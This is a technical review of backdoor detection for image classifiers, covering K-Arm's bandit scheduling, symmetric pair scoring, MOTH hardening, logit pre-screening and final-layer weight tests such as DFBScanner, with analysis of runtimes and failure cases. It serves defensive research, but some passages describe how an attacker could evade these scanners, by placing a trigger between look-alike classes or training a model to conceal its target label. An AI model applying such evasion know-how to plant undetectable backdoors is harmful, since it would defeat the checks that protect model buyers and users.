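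With 40 models, one extra mistake changes the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, so small effects would be hard to see. Round 2 models have at most 25 labels, and the best settings for a model with 1,000 labels could be different. According to the README in OpenI's copy of the code, some parameters may need tuning for other types of models. The balance between the two parts of the score may also depend on the hardware. If the program measures time in seconds, a GPU that is twice as fast doubles the shrink rate but leaves the size bonus unchanged.

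### Comparing both directions of a pair

Finding a small trigger doesn't always mean that a model has a backdoor. Shen and colleagues give the example of a dog's nose, which may make the classifier label a cat as a dog when stamped on the cat's picture. They call such patterns natural features. In model 262 from round 4, which is clean, K-Arm found a small pattern that caused class 4 signs to be classified as class 20 signs, which look similar. Neural Cleanse and ABS, a detector that looks for compromised neurons, both wrongly reported this pattern as a backdoor trigger.

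Natural features are mainly a problem in the search for label-specific backdoors. It is easy to find a pattern that makes a model classify one kind of sign as a similar one, but much harder to find one that makes it give every kind of sign the same label. Shen and colleagues report that they rarely saw natural features confused with triggers in the search for universal backdoors, and they apply their remedy only to label pairs.

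The remedy relies on similarity working in both directions. If a small change turns class 4 into class 20, a small change should turn class 20 into class 4. An attacker trains a backdoor only from source to target, so the reverse usually remains difficult. In Round 4 model 556, which has a backdoor from class 13 to class 1, a small trigger changes all class 13 images to class 1, but the reverse is much harder.

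The symmetric version of K-Arm therefore divides the score of each pair by the score of the reverse pair:

$$S^{\text{sym}}_{s \to t} = \frac{S_{s \to t}}{S_{t \to s}}$$

Here s is the source label and t the target label. Whenever the scheduler picks a pair, the optimiser works on both directions.

Suppose a pair of similar classes has triggers of sizes 400 and 420 in the two directions. If we ignore the shrink rates, the scores are 250 and 238, and their ratio is 1.05. A backdoored pair with sizes 400 and 4,000 has scores of 250 and 25, and a ratio of 10. Ordinary K-Arm would give the two pairs equal priority, but the symmetric version gives the second much higher priority.

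The ratio is another reason to doubt the printed sign, which could make both scores negative early in the search. Dividing one by the other would then give a positive number with no useful meaning. Scores are always positive with the sign that the explanation implies.

On the TrojAI training models from rounds 2 to 4, the symmetric version raised average accuracy from 78% to 89% and roughly doubled the scan time.

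The method fails if the attacker's source and target look alike. In round 2 model 22, the backdoor changes class 13 to class 12, and the two signs differ only in the symbol at the centre. The triggers in the two directions shrank at the same pace, so the ratio stayed close to 1 and the scheduler rarely chose the pair. It used most of its rounds on the pair from class 5 to class 1 instead. The trigger for that pair never became small enough, so K-Arm reported the model as clean.

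The ratio can favour the wrong pair because it ignores absolute size. A pair with triggers of sizes 4,000 and 40,000 also has a ratio of 10, although neither trigger is small enough to suggest a backdoor. Such a pair can take up rounds needed to find the real backdoor, but it won't cause a false alarm because K-Arm still compares the trigger size with the threshold at the end.

Shen and colleagues write that it is unclear how an attacker could adapt to the scheduler. Judging from Model 22, an attacker might adapt to the symmetric version by planting the backdoor between two classes that already look alike. This limits the attacker's choice of target, but the backdoor could still do harm, for example by making a classifier mistake one speed limit sign for another.

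### Scheduling pairs to harden a model

Small natural triggers also occur between classes that don't look alike. In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao, Liu and colleagues found a trigger of about 205 pixels, roughly a 14 × 14 square, that made a normally trained ImageNet model from a widely used repository classify turtles as birds. The trigger that made it classify dogs as cats was larger, at about 350 pixels, although dogs and cats look more alike. Each trigger worked on more than 90% of the images of its source class.

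The two groups share several members but view such triggers differently. Shen and colleagues argue that natural features shouldn't count against a model, and want the detector to ignore them. Tao and colleagues think natural triggers are as harmful as planted ones, because an attacker can use either. Their method, MOTH (Model Orthogonalization), retrains the model so that small triggers stop working.

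MOTH defines the distance from one class to another as the size of the smallest trigger that changes the first into the second. In each training step, it picks a pair of classes and inverts triggers in both directions. It then stamps the triggers on training images and updates the model on those images with their correct labels. The model learns to ignore these triggers, so the next ones have to be larger.

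Each arm is an unordered pair of classes, which gives N(N − 1)/2 arms, or 45 for ten classes and 903 for the 43 traffic signs of GTSRB. As in K-Arm, the scheduler picks an arm at random with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks the most promising one. A pair is promising if training has recently increased its distance. In one model, the distance from bird to horse rose from 37 to 61 within 38 training steps and then stopped growing. The distance between deer and horse barely grew, so further training on that pair would have wasted time.

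For a pair that the scheduler has selected q times, the measure of recent gain is

$$v_{s \to t} = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{q-i} \frac{d^{\,i}_{s \to t} - d^{\,i-1}_{s \to t}}{d^{\,i-1}_{s \to t}}$$

where dⁱ is the distance after the pair's i-th turn. Each turn contributes its relative gain, and the weight of older gains halves with every new turn. If a distance grows by 20% and then stalls, v goes from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05. A stalled pair therefore soon loses its place, whereas label 1 in the four-label example kept the highest score because of its size bonus. The order "new minus old" is correct here, since MOTH wants distances to grow.

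To avoid a separate warm-up run for every pair, Tao and colleagues run one universal trigger optimisation for each of the N target labels. During each run, they record how much the loss falls for each source class, using 10 images per class. A large fall means that the class started far from the target, which they take as a sign that the pair's distance has room to grow. The scheduler relies on these estimates at first, then shifts gradually to the measured gains over the next 1,000 training steps.

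Tao and colleagues tested this shortcut on a ten-class model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Training took 30 minutes with the shortcut and 52 minutes with a separate warm-up for every pair, and the final distances were almost the same. The shortcut probably wouldn't work as well for finding a label-specific backdoor, because a universal run is unlikely to find a trigger planted for a single source.

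The scheduler saved more time than the warm-up did. On the same CIFAR-10 model, training with the scheduler took 30 minutes, increased the average distance by 109%, and reduced test accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Without the scheduler, training took 120 minutes, increased the distance by 113%, and reduced accuracy by 2.7 points. On 30 TrojAI models, MOTH took 118 minutes on average and increased distances by 232%, while training on all pairs equally took 1,122 minutes and increased them by 240%.

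These results don't apply directly to backdoor scanning. A hardening method can neglect one pair out of 903 with hardly any change in the average distance, but a scanner that neglects one pair may miss the only backdoor in the model.

Hardening a model can make a later scan more reliable. A leading TrojAI scanner had wrongly flagged 32 clean models in round 4. After Tao and colleagues hardened those models, the scanner flagged only 6 of them and still found all the backdoored models it had found before. Those 6 contained nearly identical classes. In one of them, two signs differed by a single arrow. Hardening increased the distance between the two signs from 1,842 to 3,964, which was still smaller than an injected trigger of size 4,215.

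K-Arm and MOTH both measure progress by the size of a mask, which suits patches but not triggers that change nearly every pixel, such as colour filters or slight warping of the image. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how much the original and altered images differ in the internal features of a separately trained network. K-Arm's score would need a similar change before it could rank arms for such triggers.

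## What the scheduling analysis shows for many arms

In an appendix, Shen and colleagues calculate how long K-Arm should take on average and argue that it is faster than both exhaustive search and pre-selection. The claim is probably true for most backdoored models with many labels, but their proof doesn't cover such models, and the analysis leaves out clean models.

### The expected time

Suppose that the target's trigger needs R rounds to reach its final size and that every round takes the same time t. The warm-up takes 2K rounds, after which the target still needs R − 2. Let p be the probability that the target has the highest score when the scheduler goes by score, which it does with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it picks at random, and hits the target one time in K. The chance q that a given round goes to the target is therefore

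$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

The target waits 1/q rounds on average for each turn and needs R − 2 turns, so the expected time is

$$E[T] = 2Kt + \frac{(R-2)\,t}{q}$$

An exhaustive search finishes one arm before it starts the next. The target is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, so a search that stops as soon as it finds a small enough trigger runs (K + 1)/2 arms on average, which takes (K + 1)Rt/2. The original Neural Cleanse compares the trigger sizes of all labels, so it always takes the full KRt.

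Shen and colleagues give R = 50 and K = 5 as typical of TrojAI round 1, and K = 1,000 for ImageNet. The table below uses R = 50 throughout, their ε = 0.3, and an assumed p of 0.5. Times are in rounds, or multiples of t.

| | 5 arms | 1,000 arms | 1,000,000 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm, warm-up | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| K-Arm, after warm-up | 117 | 137 | 137 |
| K-Arm, total | 127 | 2,137 | 2,000,137 |
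| Exhaustive search, average | 150 | 25,025 | 25,000,025 |

With five arms, K-Arm cuts the running time by only 15%. With 1,000 arms, it is almost 12 times as fast, and warm-up takes up nearly all of its running time. A perfect scheduler that gave every round after warm-up to the target arm would need 2,048 rounds, so a better score for choosing arms could save at most 4%. For large K, the speed-up can't exceed about R/4, or 12.5 in this example, unless the defender shortens the warm-up or removes arms beforehand.

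The last column is for an ImageNet model in which the defender looks for both universal and label-specific backdoors. K-Arm runs two million rounds on it before the scheduler makes its first choice. At one second per round, that would take 23 days.

Measured times agree with the formula for universal backdoors but not for label-specific ones. On ImageNet models with universal backdoors, Shen and colleagues report about 221,000 seconds per model for Neural Cleanse and 19,000 for K-Arm without pre-screening, a ratio of about 12. The match is partly luck, because half the models in those averages were clean. On ImageNet models with label-specific backdoors, K-Arm without pre-screening took 86,000 seconds. To warm up all pairs in that time, it would have had to complete about 23 rounds per second, so the experiment probably covered fewer pairs or used much shorter rounds than the analysis assumes.

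### A gap in the proof

Shen and colleagues start their proof from the claim that q is usually much higher than 2/K. Putting q = 2/K into the formula gives an upper limit for K-Arm's expected time:

$$E[T] < 2Kt + \frac{K(R-2)\,t}{2} = \frac{KRt}{2} + Kt$$

The exhaustive search takes KRt/2 + Rt/2. K-Arm's limit is lower only if K is less than R/2, and the K-Arm paper accordingly adds that R is "usually larger than" 2K.

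With R = 50, the condition requires fewer than 25 arms. A search for universal backdoors meets it if the model has at most 24 labels. A search that also covers label-specific backdoors has N² arms, so it fails the condition with as few as five labels. In the ImageNet case, 2K is 2,000, or 40 times R.

The conclusion survives if we compare the two expected times directly. K-Arm is faster when

$$q > \frac{2(R-2)}{K(R-4) + R}$$

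With 1,000 arms and R = 50, the right-hand side is 0.0021, only slightly above the 2/K that the proof started from. The target's score then has to be the highest in 0.26% of the choices made by score, compared with 40% when there are five arms. The proof therefore covers small models, where K-Arm's advantage is least certain, but not large ones, where K-Arm can tolerate the most error.

The appendix also compares K-Arm with pre-selection, assuming that the target is among the arms kept. If pre-selection also gives every arm two rounds and then finishes the best m one by one, it reaches the target after 2Kt + (m + 1)(R − 2)t/2 on average. With 1,000 labels and m = 100, this is 4,424 rounds, about twice as many as K-Arm needs. The gap is much smaller than with exhaustive search because both methods run the same 2,000 rounds at the start.

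### When the score does not favour the target

The value p = 0.5 is an assumption, and the expected time depends heavily on p when p is small. For 1,000 arms, the formula gives the following times.

| p | Expected rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,137 |
| 0.1 | 2,683 |
| 0.01 | 8,575 |
| 0.001 (no better than chance) | 50,000 |
| 0 | 162,000 |

If the score never favours the target, K-Arm selects it only through random picks, just 3 times in 10,000 rounds. It then needs about 160,000 rounds after the warm-up, more than three times the 50,000 needed to finish every label.

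This is the worst case, because the target may not need all its remaining rounds from random picks. One or two might shrink its trigger enough for it to be picked by score, as in the four-label example. The target is picked at random once every 3,333 rounds on average. If it needs one such pick and p is 0.5 from then on, the search takes about 5,500 rounds. The search remains faster than the exhaustive average of 25,025 rounds unless the target needs seven or more random picks.

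A particular arm is picked at random once every K/ε rounds on average. That is 3.3K rounds here, compared with 2K for the whole warm-up, and would be 3.3 million rounds for a million arms. Random picks therefore offer little protection against overlooking an arm when there are many. Raising ε would shorten the wait but leave fewer rounds for the arms with the best scores.

### Why p is not constant

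The formula treats each choice as an independent draw with the same p. In the actual method, the scores at any moment are fixed, so whether the target has the highest score is not random. Once the target takes the lead, it will often keep it, but it can also fall behind and stay there for a long time. p probably also falls as K grows, because with more clean arms, one of them is more likely to have a high score.

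Using an average p can understate the number of rounds K-Arm needs. Suppose that in a 1,000-label setting p is 1 for 90% of models and 0 for the other 10%, roughly the share of TrojAI targets that never ranked first. K-Arm then needs 2,069 rounds per model in the first group and 162,000 per model in the second, or about 18,000 on average. If p were 0.9 for every model, K-Arm would need 2,076.

In the same example, a shorter expected time does not always mean a higher probability of finishing within a fixed time limit, as Shen and colleagues assume when they argue for K-Arm's accuracy. With a limit of 50,000 rounds, K-Arm would finish the target in 90% of these models, while an exhaustive search would finish it in all of them, even though its average time of 25,025 rounds is longer. In the remaining 10%, K-Arm would give the target only about 14 of the 48 rounds it needs. With a limit of 10,000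 rounds, K-Arm would still finish the target in 90% of the models, but the exhaustive search would finish it in only 20%. K-Arm is therefore better under a tight limit, as in TrojAI, but an auditor with enough time for a full search could miss backdoors that the search would find by using K-Arm instead.

### Clean models

The expected-time formula doesn't apply to a clean model because there is no target label for the search to finish. K-Arm normally uses its whole budget on a clean model, while an exhaustive search ends after KR rounds, which is 50,000 rounds for 1,000 labels.

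K-Arm's speed-up on a mixed set of models therefore depends on the budget the defender chooses. If half the models are clean and the budget is 50,000 rounds, K-Arm averages about 26,000 rounds per model and the exhaustive search 37,500, so the speed-up falls from a factor of 12 to 1.4. Most models that an auditor checks may well be clean, in which case the average number of rounds would be close to the budget.

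A smaller budget saves more time but makes slow targets easier to miss. A defender who wants a 95% chance that the target is picked at random at least once needs about 10,000 rounds after the warm-up, or 12,000 in total, plus any rounds the target needs afterwards. Taken literally, the formula with p = 0.5 would justify a budget of only 2,200 rounds, because independent draws rarely fall far from their average.

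### Successive Halving with a fixed end

Successive Halving repeatedly discards the worse half of the arms, and the defender knows its running time in advance. The method comes from Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, which studied how to find the best arm within a given budget when each pull gives a random reward. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* extended the analysis to a setting that fits trigger inversion better, in which each arm is an optimisation run that approaches a final value at an unknown speed.

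For 1,000 labels, a defender could start with the same two rounds per arm as K-Arm and double the number at each stage.

| Stage | Arms | Rounds per arm | Total rounds in the stage | Rounds per arm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 6 |
| 3 | 250 | 8 | 2,000 | 14 |
| 4 | 125 | 16 | 2,000 | 30 |
| 5 | 63 | 32 | 2,016 | 62 |

By the end, 63 labels have had 62 rounds each, more than the 50 the target needs in this example. The total is about 10,000 rounds, a fifth of a full search, and a clean model takes no longer than a backdoored one. K-Arm is almost five times as fast on a backdoored model with p = 0.5. When half the models in a set are clean, K-Arm uses fewer rounds on average only if its budget is below about 17,900.

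The target has to be in the better half after 2, 6, 14 and 30 rounds. The first cut is the most dangerous for a slow target, but postponing it lengthens the search. The search takes 16,000 rounds in total if the first stage lasts four rounds, and 24,000 if it lasts eight.

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) addresses the same difficulty in hyperparameter optimisation, the search for good training settings such as the learning rate. With a fixed budget, one can try many settings briefly or a few for longer, and it is hard to know in advance which is better. Hyperband runs Successive Halving several times, starting with many settings and a short first stage, then using fewer settings and a longer first stage in each later run. This works because many different settings can train a good model, so leaving some out does little harm. But a backdoor usually has one target label, so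 a run that starts with a random quarter of the labels will miss it three times out of four. A defender who wants a longer first stage therefore has to run it on every label.

Keeping more finalists may be a better use of computation than predicting which runs will finish best. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, simulated Successive Halving on models that predict clicks on advertisements. Each trial drew 256 training runs from a pool of 512 and made no cuts during the first 10% of training. When the method kept at least 32 finalists, the best run was among them in all 100 trials. Lin and colleagues also tried ranking runs by their predicted final performance, to avoid cutting those that start slowly. The predictions needed some complete runs as training data, and using the same computation to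 keep extra finalists worked better.

For the 1,000 labels, skipping the last cut leaves 125 finalists, about the same share as 32 out of 256, and raises the total only from 10,000 to 12,000 rounds. But this helps only with targets that survive the earlier cuts, and the experiment provides little evidence about backdoors that an attacker has designed to start slowly.

Ranking goes wrong when the curves of two arms cross after a cut. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected curves of classifier performance against the amount of training data, and found that crossings made selection by Successive Halving harder. About 14% of the curves were significantly irregular, for example because performance got worse with more data or suddenly improved. In K-Arm, the recorded trigger size can't get worse, but the curves can still cross, as they did in TrojAI model 18.

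### What any scheduler has to spend

*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* shows that two arms are certain to be in the right order once each is within half the final gap of its own final value. If a planted trigger ends at 250 pixels and a clean one at 1,000, both have to be within 375 pixels of their final sizes. The paper proves that Successive Halving finds the best arm if the budget is large enough for all such comparisons, and the required budget depends on how quickly the arms settle. If that speed is unknown, no algorithm can rule out an arm with certainty, because its trigger might still shrink. This also applies to an exhaustive search, which has to stop each run at some point.

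Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2023), in *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, prove a lower limit on the budget for arms that improve with each pull but by less and less. Let Δ_i be the final gap between the best arm and arm i, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let β > 1 measure how quickly the improvements die away. With any budget T below

$$\sum_{i \neq i^*} \left(\frac{1}{8\Delta_i}\right)^{\frac{1}{\beta-1}}$$

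where i* is the best arm, every algorithm can meet a problem on which it does no better than a random guess. Each inferior arm needs enough pulls to show that it won't overtake the best one later.

If β = 2 and all the gaps are 0.05, the limit is 2.5 rounds per arm, or about 2,500 rounds for 1,000 arms and 2.5 million for a million. Other values change the figure per arm, but with equal gaps the total always grows in proportion to the number of arms. K-Arm's long warm-up therefore partly reflects the difficulty of the problem, not only its design. The limit applies to the hardest problems, and a particular model may be much easier. It also assumes that the scheduler learns about an arm only by pulling it, so it doesn't cover schedulers that also use information that takes less computation to get, such as logits on clean images.

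Assuming that improvements shrink also makes it possible to drop arms without relying on p or random picks. *Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits* (2020), which deals with choosing a learning algorithm and its settings, assumes that an arm will improve no faster than its latest rate until the end. Its method drops an arm if improving at that rate would still not bring it above what another arm has already reached.

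A backdoor scanner could instead project each arm's trigger size from its latest rate of shrinkage and drop the arm if the projection stays above the detection threshold. An arm at 5,000 pixels that shrank by 50 in its last round would still be at 2,600 after 48 more rounds, far above a threshold of 300, so the scanner would drop it. The target in the four-label example had just shrunk from 2,600 to 2,000 pixels and would need only three more rounds at that rate, so the scanner would keep it. On a clean model, the search could end once no remaining arm is projected to reach the threshold. But the scanner would drop an arm after a single failed round, because its latest rate would be zero. It would therefore permanently discard a target that stalls and then shrinks suddenly.

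### Use in backdoor scanners

No published backdoor scanner seems to use Successive Halving in full, although pre-selection is effectively a version with one cut. Two recent detectors do not schedule their searches at all. One of them, *DeBackdoor* (2025), which doesn't need the model's gradients, searches for a trigger separately for each target label because a trigger that works for one label doesn't work for others. It uses simulated annealing, which tries random changes and accepts fewer that make the trigger worse as the search goes on. A defender could probably pause these searches and rank the labels by their best triggers so far.

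*DISTIL* (2025) reconstructs triggers with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. It loops over every source-target pair in the defender's candidate sets. Halving would be harder to add, because a half-finished reconstruction is still partly noise and may be a poor guide to the final trigger. If the same 1,000 classes are candidate sources and targets, the loop covers 999,000 pairs, and each needs at least one complete reconstruction.

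## Discarding labels before any optimisation

With thousands of arms, the warm-up takes nearly all of K-Arm's search time. Shen and colleagues shorten it with a pre-screening step that discards most arms using the model's logits on clean images. This works because a backdoor usually also changes how a model responds to images without the trigger.

### Why the target label stands out on clean images

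Suppose an attacker stamps a small patch on pictures of dogs, cats and ships and labels them all "lorry". The patch leaves most of each object visible, so the network learns to associate "lorry" with dogs, cats and ships as well as with the patch. Shen and colleagues argue that the logit for "lorry" is therefore consistently high on clean images, although not higher than the logit for the correct label.

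Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, trace this effect to the network's final layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers z, its features. The final layer holds a row of weights W_i for each label i, and the logit of label i is the product W_i · z, usually plus a constant, the bias. Each training image changes the row by

$$\Delta W_i = \eta \, (y_i - \hat{y}_i) \, z$$

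Here η is the learning rate, y_i is 1 for the label on the training image and 0 for all other labels, and ŷ_i is the probability that the model currently gives to label i.

Training on a clean picture of a dog moves the "dog" row towards the dog's features and every other row away from them. Training on a stamped picture of a dog labelled "lorry" moves the "lorry" row towards the features of both the dog and the patch. Over the whole training set, the target's row moves towards the features of every class, whereas an ordinary row moves only towards those of its own class.

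Training on clean images probably doesn't undo this completely. It pushes the "lorry" row away from dog features in proportion to the probability of "lorry", which is close to zero once the model recognises dogs. After that, training hardly lowers the "lorry" logit, which can stay second or third highest on pictures of dogs.

With a label-specific backdoor, the target's row moves only towards the features of the source class. The target should then stand out only on clean images of that class, so the defender has to check each class separately.

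### K-Arm's rule

For universal backdoors, K-Arm keeps a label if its logit is among the top 25% of labels on at least 65% of the clean images. For label-specific backdoors, it keeps a source-target pair if the target's logit is among the top 25% on at least 90% of the source label's images.

In a model with 20 labels, the top 25% are the five highest logits. If the defender has 10 images of each class, or 200 in all, a label must be in the top five on at least 130 of them to stay in the search for universal backdoors. The pair from "dog" to "lorry" stays in if "lorry" is in the top five on at least 9 of the 10 dog images.

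One forward pass per image produces the logits of all the labels, so the same passes provide the statistics for all N labels and N(N − 1) pairs. For 1,000 labels with 20 images each, that is 20,000 forward passes and a table of a million counts. Optimising a trigger for a single label takes more computation than this, because even one epoch over the same images requires computing gradients as well.

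On ImageNet models with universal backdoors, Shen and colleagues reduced the 1,000 labels to 20 without losing accuracy. In the earlier example, where the target needs 50 rounds and has the highest score half the time, this would cut K-Arm's expected time from 2,137 rounds to about 172. Random picks would also become useful again. Each remaining label would get one every 67 rounds on average instead of every 3,333, so the scheduler would be much less likely to pass over a slow target. A full search of the 20 labels would take 1,000 rounds, which also limits the time needed for a clean model.

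### How many arms can pass

The rule alone guarantees a much smaller saving. Let a_i be the share of images on which label i is in the top quarter. A quarter of the labels are in the top quarter on every image, whatever the model does, so these shares add up to a fixed total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i = 0.25\,N$$

Every label that passes has a share of at least 0.65. If M labels pass, their shares add up to at least 0.65M, which cannot exceed the total, so

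$$M \le \frac{0.25}{0.65}\,N \approx 0.38\,N$$

For pairs, the same argument applies to the images of each source label, with 0.9 in place of 0.65, so at most 28% of the targets can pass. The true figure is slightly lower because the source label normally takes one of the top places.

For an ImageNet model, as many as 384 labels could therefore remain in the search for universal backdoors, and about 276,000 pairs in the search for label-specific ones. The searches would be only 2.6 and 3.6 times smaller, respectively, and the number of pairs would still grow with the square of N. The fiftyfold reduction on ImageNet is an empirical result for the models that Shen and colleagues tested.

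Reductions should be large for universal backdoors, because a clean label normally has a high logit only on images that resemble its own class. "Goldfish" may be in the top quarter for most pictures of fish, but it is unlikely to be there for fire engines, sofas and cathedrals as well. Few clean labels should rank that high on 65% of such varied images.

This reason doesn't apply to pairs, since all the images come from one class. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and for a picture of one breed, the others could easily all be among the top 250 labels. Dogs alone could then contribute over 10,000 pairs. Natural features also produce small triggers for these pairs, so the screen tends to keep the pairs most likely to cause false alarms. K-Arm's check in both directions therefore matters more after pre-screening.

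The rule also needs enough labels to work. With five labels, a quarter is 1.25 labels, and the correct label normally ranks first on clean images, so the rule could discard every pair, depending on how the program rounds. Shen and colleagues report no results with pre-screening for TrojAI round 1, where every model has five labels.

### When pre-screening discards the true pair

In an appendix, Shen and colleagues describe a backdoored model on which K-Arm fails, model 18 from round 4. It has 19 labels, and so 342 source-target pairs, and its backdoor changes class 14 to class 8. Pre-screening kept only 13 pairs and discarded the true one, because the target's logit was in the top quarter on 60% of the source label's images and the method requires 90%. K-Arm then searched the 13 clean pairs, found no small trigger and reported the model as clean.

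Having few images makes such errors more likely. Round 4 models come with two to five images per class, so a 90% threshold requires the target to be in the top quarter on every image. Suppose the target of a true pair is in the top quarter on 95% of all possible images of the source. The chance that it is there on all five of five given images is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the rule would discard the true pair 23% of the time. With 20 images, the target would need to be in the top quarter on at least 18, and the rule would discard the pair only about 8% of the time. A defender with few images could therefore reasonably set a lower threshold.

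Shen and colleagues tested other thresholds on 40 models from round 2, half with universal and half with label-specific backdoors. They set the share of top labels to 15%, 25% or 35%. The required share of images was 55%, 65% or 75% for universal backdoors and 70%, 80% or 90% for label-specific ones. With 15% of labels, the screen discarded some true targets and detection accuracy fell. With 35%, it kept more of them but the search took longer. Changing the required share of images affected accuracy and time less.

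Even the default settings discarded the true pair in some models with label-specific backdoors. Still, on the training sets of rounds 2 to 4, pre-screening made K-Arm more than ten times as fast with little loss of accuracy.

Like pre-selection, pre-screening limits the detection rate to the share of targets that it keeps. A defender could ease this limit by setting rejected arms aside instead of deleting them, and returning to them if time remains, starting with those that came closest to passing.

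In one experiment, pre-screening detected backdoors that were hard to find by trigger inversion. The input-aware dynamic attack uses a different trigger for each image, so the smallest trigger that works on all images may not be unusually small. Shen and colleagues raised the required share of images to 70% and used pre-screening alone as the detector. It found the backdoored CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models without a false alarm. In the two models they plotted, the target label's share of images was 35% larger than any other label's.

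### Models trained to hide the target

Shen and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 models whose training made the target label less conspicuous on clean images.

| Strength of the concealment | Model accuracy | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 100% |
| Weak | 78.1% | 100% |
| Medium | 71.4% | 70% |
| Strong | 65.5% | 40% |

At a still higher strength, accuracy fell to 35.4% and the backdoor no longer worked. Concealment was therefore possible, but only with a large loss of accuracy. A buyer who knows what accuracy is normal for the task would probably be suspicious of a model that loses 14.5 percentage points, but a buyer with an unusual dataset may not know what is normal.

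The test used only 10 models, all with ten labels. To avoid the screen, the target has to stay out of the top two or three places in such a model, but out of the top 250 in a model with 1,000 labels. The loss of accuracy could be quite different with 1,000 labels, and it is hard to tell from the CIFAR-10 figures whether it would be larger or smaller.

### Reading the target from the final layer

The change in the target's row also suggests a test that needs no images. Most networks pass their features through a ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, so the features that training adds to the target's row are never negative. Fields and colleagues therefore expect this row to have a higher average weight than the others.

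They compute the average weight w_i of each row and sort the rows from smallest to largest. Then they apply Dixon's Q-test, a statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample:

$$Q = \frac{w_{\text{largest}} - w_{\text{second largest}}}{w_{\text{largest}} - w_{\text{smallest}}}$$

If the largest average is 0.020, the second largest 0.008 and the smallest −0.004, Q is 0.012/0.024 = 0.5. For a model with eight labels, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, and the label whose row has the largest average is the suspected target. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes the same test with row sums instead of averages, which gives the same Q because all the rows have the same number of weights.

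On TrojAI models with polygon triggers, the test with a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean models. It was less reliable for colour filters, which change the whole image. Fields and colleagues write that it missed 2% of these backdoors with 9% false alarms, but their table shows 16.3% missed at that false alarm rate.

The signature also appeared in models with many labels. On GTSRB, which has 43 labels, the test separated 40 backdoored models from 20 clean ones without error. In two backdoored versions of VGG-Face, which Fields and colleagues describe as having 2,000 classes, the target's average weight was a clear outlier. Averaging the rows of the final layer takes a fraction of a second, whereas a full search of such a model would take an estimated 17 days.

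The test failed on an age classifier. The backdoor raised the average weight in the target's row there too, but only slightly, and that average had been unusually low before.

The argument assumes that the trigger works on every class. If only one class out of 1,000 is the source, the target's row gains the features of one extra class instead of 999, and its average may hardly change.

### Combining 62 indicators

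Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examined why the average weight is a good guide in some models and useless in others. Let z be the features of a clean image and δ the change that the trigger makes to them. The backdoor works if the target t beats every other label j on the stamped image:

$$W_t \cdot (z + \delta) + b_t \; > \; W_j \cdot (z + \delta) + b_j$$

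where b is the bias. Training can satisfy this in several ways. It can increase the weights in the whole row, change only the weights for features that the trigger affects, or increase the bias b_t. Which of these happens depends on the trigger, the network and the dataset.

In one CIFAR-10 model, the target label's weights looked ordinary on average, but its bias was the largest of any label. In two others, the target's row had a long tail of low weights, which pulled the distribution down. A test for a high average weight would probably miss all three.

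The detector DFBScanner computes 12 statistics for each label, including the mean, variance and L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of the label's row of weights, the bias, and how far the row's direction differs from those of the other rows. For each statistic, it also computes four measures of how unusual the label's value is among the model's labels, such as the number of standard deviations from the mean. This gives 60 indicators, and two combinations of weight and bias bring the total to 62.

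The detector scores each label by averaging the chosen indicators. It then compares the scores of all the labels with the average scores from clean models, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the proportions of two lists of numbers match. If the similarity is below a threshold, the detector reports a backdoor and names the highest-scoring label as the target. The best version, which chooses its indicators separately for each combination of network and dataset, found about 97% of the backdoored models, compared with 64% for the average-weight test, and took about a millisecond per model.

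### The reference models

Setting up DFBScanner requires other models. Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators, set the threshold and compute the average clean scores. Their experiments covered 18 combinations of network and dataset, so they had about nine clean models for each. DFBScanner compares models label by label, so the reference models should have the same classes as the model being examined.

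Training reference models is practical for a standard dataset, because the defender can reuse them for every later scan. It is much harder for a model that recognises 1,283 people's faces, because someone who has downloaded the finished model usually doesn't have the photographs to train others like it. With a large network, training even a few reference models could take longer than the trigger search that DFBScanner is meant to avoid.

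The number of backdoored reference models matters less. Using only one model for each combination of attack, network and dataset changed detection rates by less than one percentage point. When the reference models covered only half of the attacks, the rates fell by at most two points.

Yu and colleagues also tried a version without reference models. It takes a batch of models with the same network and dataset, compares their scores, and flags the models whose scores differ from the rest. When each batch contained one backdoored model, it found all 18. With three in each batch, it found 51 of 54. It raised at most one false alarm among the 382 clean models. A model-sharing website might have such batches, but a buyer with a single model does not.

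### Ranking labels for trigger inversion

Only the first decision, whether the model has a backdoor at all, needs clean models for comparison. The scores come from the suspect model's final layer. A defender could compute them with all 62 indicators, sort the labels by score, and run trigger inversion on the top few. Yu and colleagues don't use the scores this way, but their results suggest it could work well for universal backdoors.

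Across 780 backdoored models, the best single indicator gave the true target label the highest value in 67.3% of the CIFAR-10 models, 94.3% of the GTSRB models and 89.3% of the models for TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels. A shortlist of the 5 or 10 highest-ranked labels would contain the target more often, because the target would not have to rank first. The higher figures for the two datasets with more labels are encouraging, although 200 labels is still far fewer than the thousands in face recognition.

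On the YouTube Face model, inverting triggers for 10 labels would take under two and a half minutes, instead of 5.2 hours for all labels. The inversion would also correct a weakness of the ranking, which always gives some label the highest score, even when the model is clean. In a clean model, none of the 10 labels should produce an unusually small trigger.

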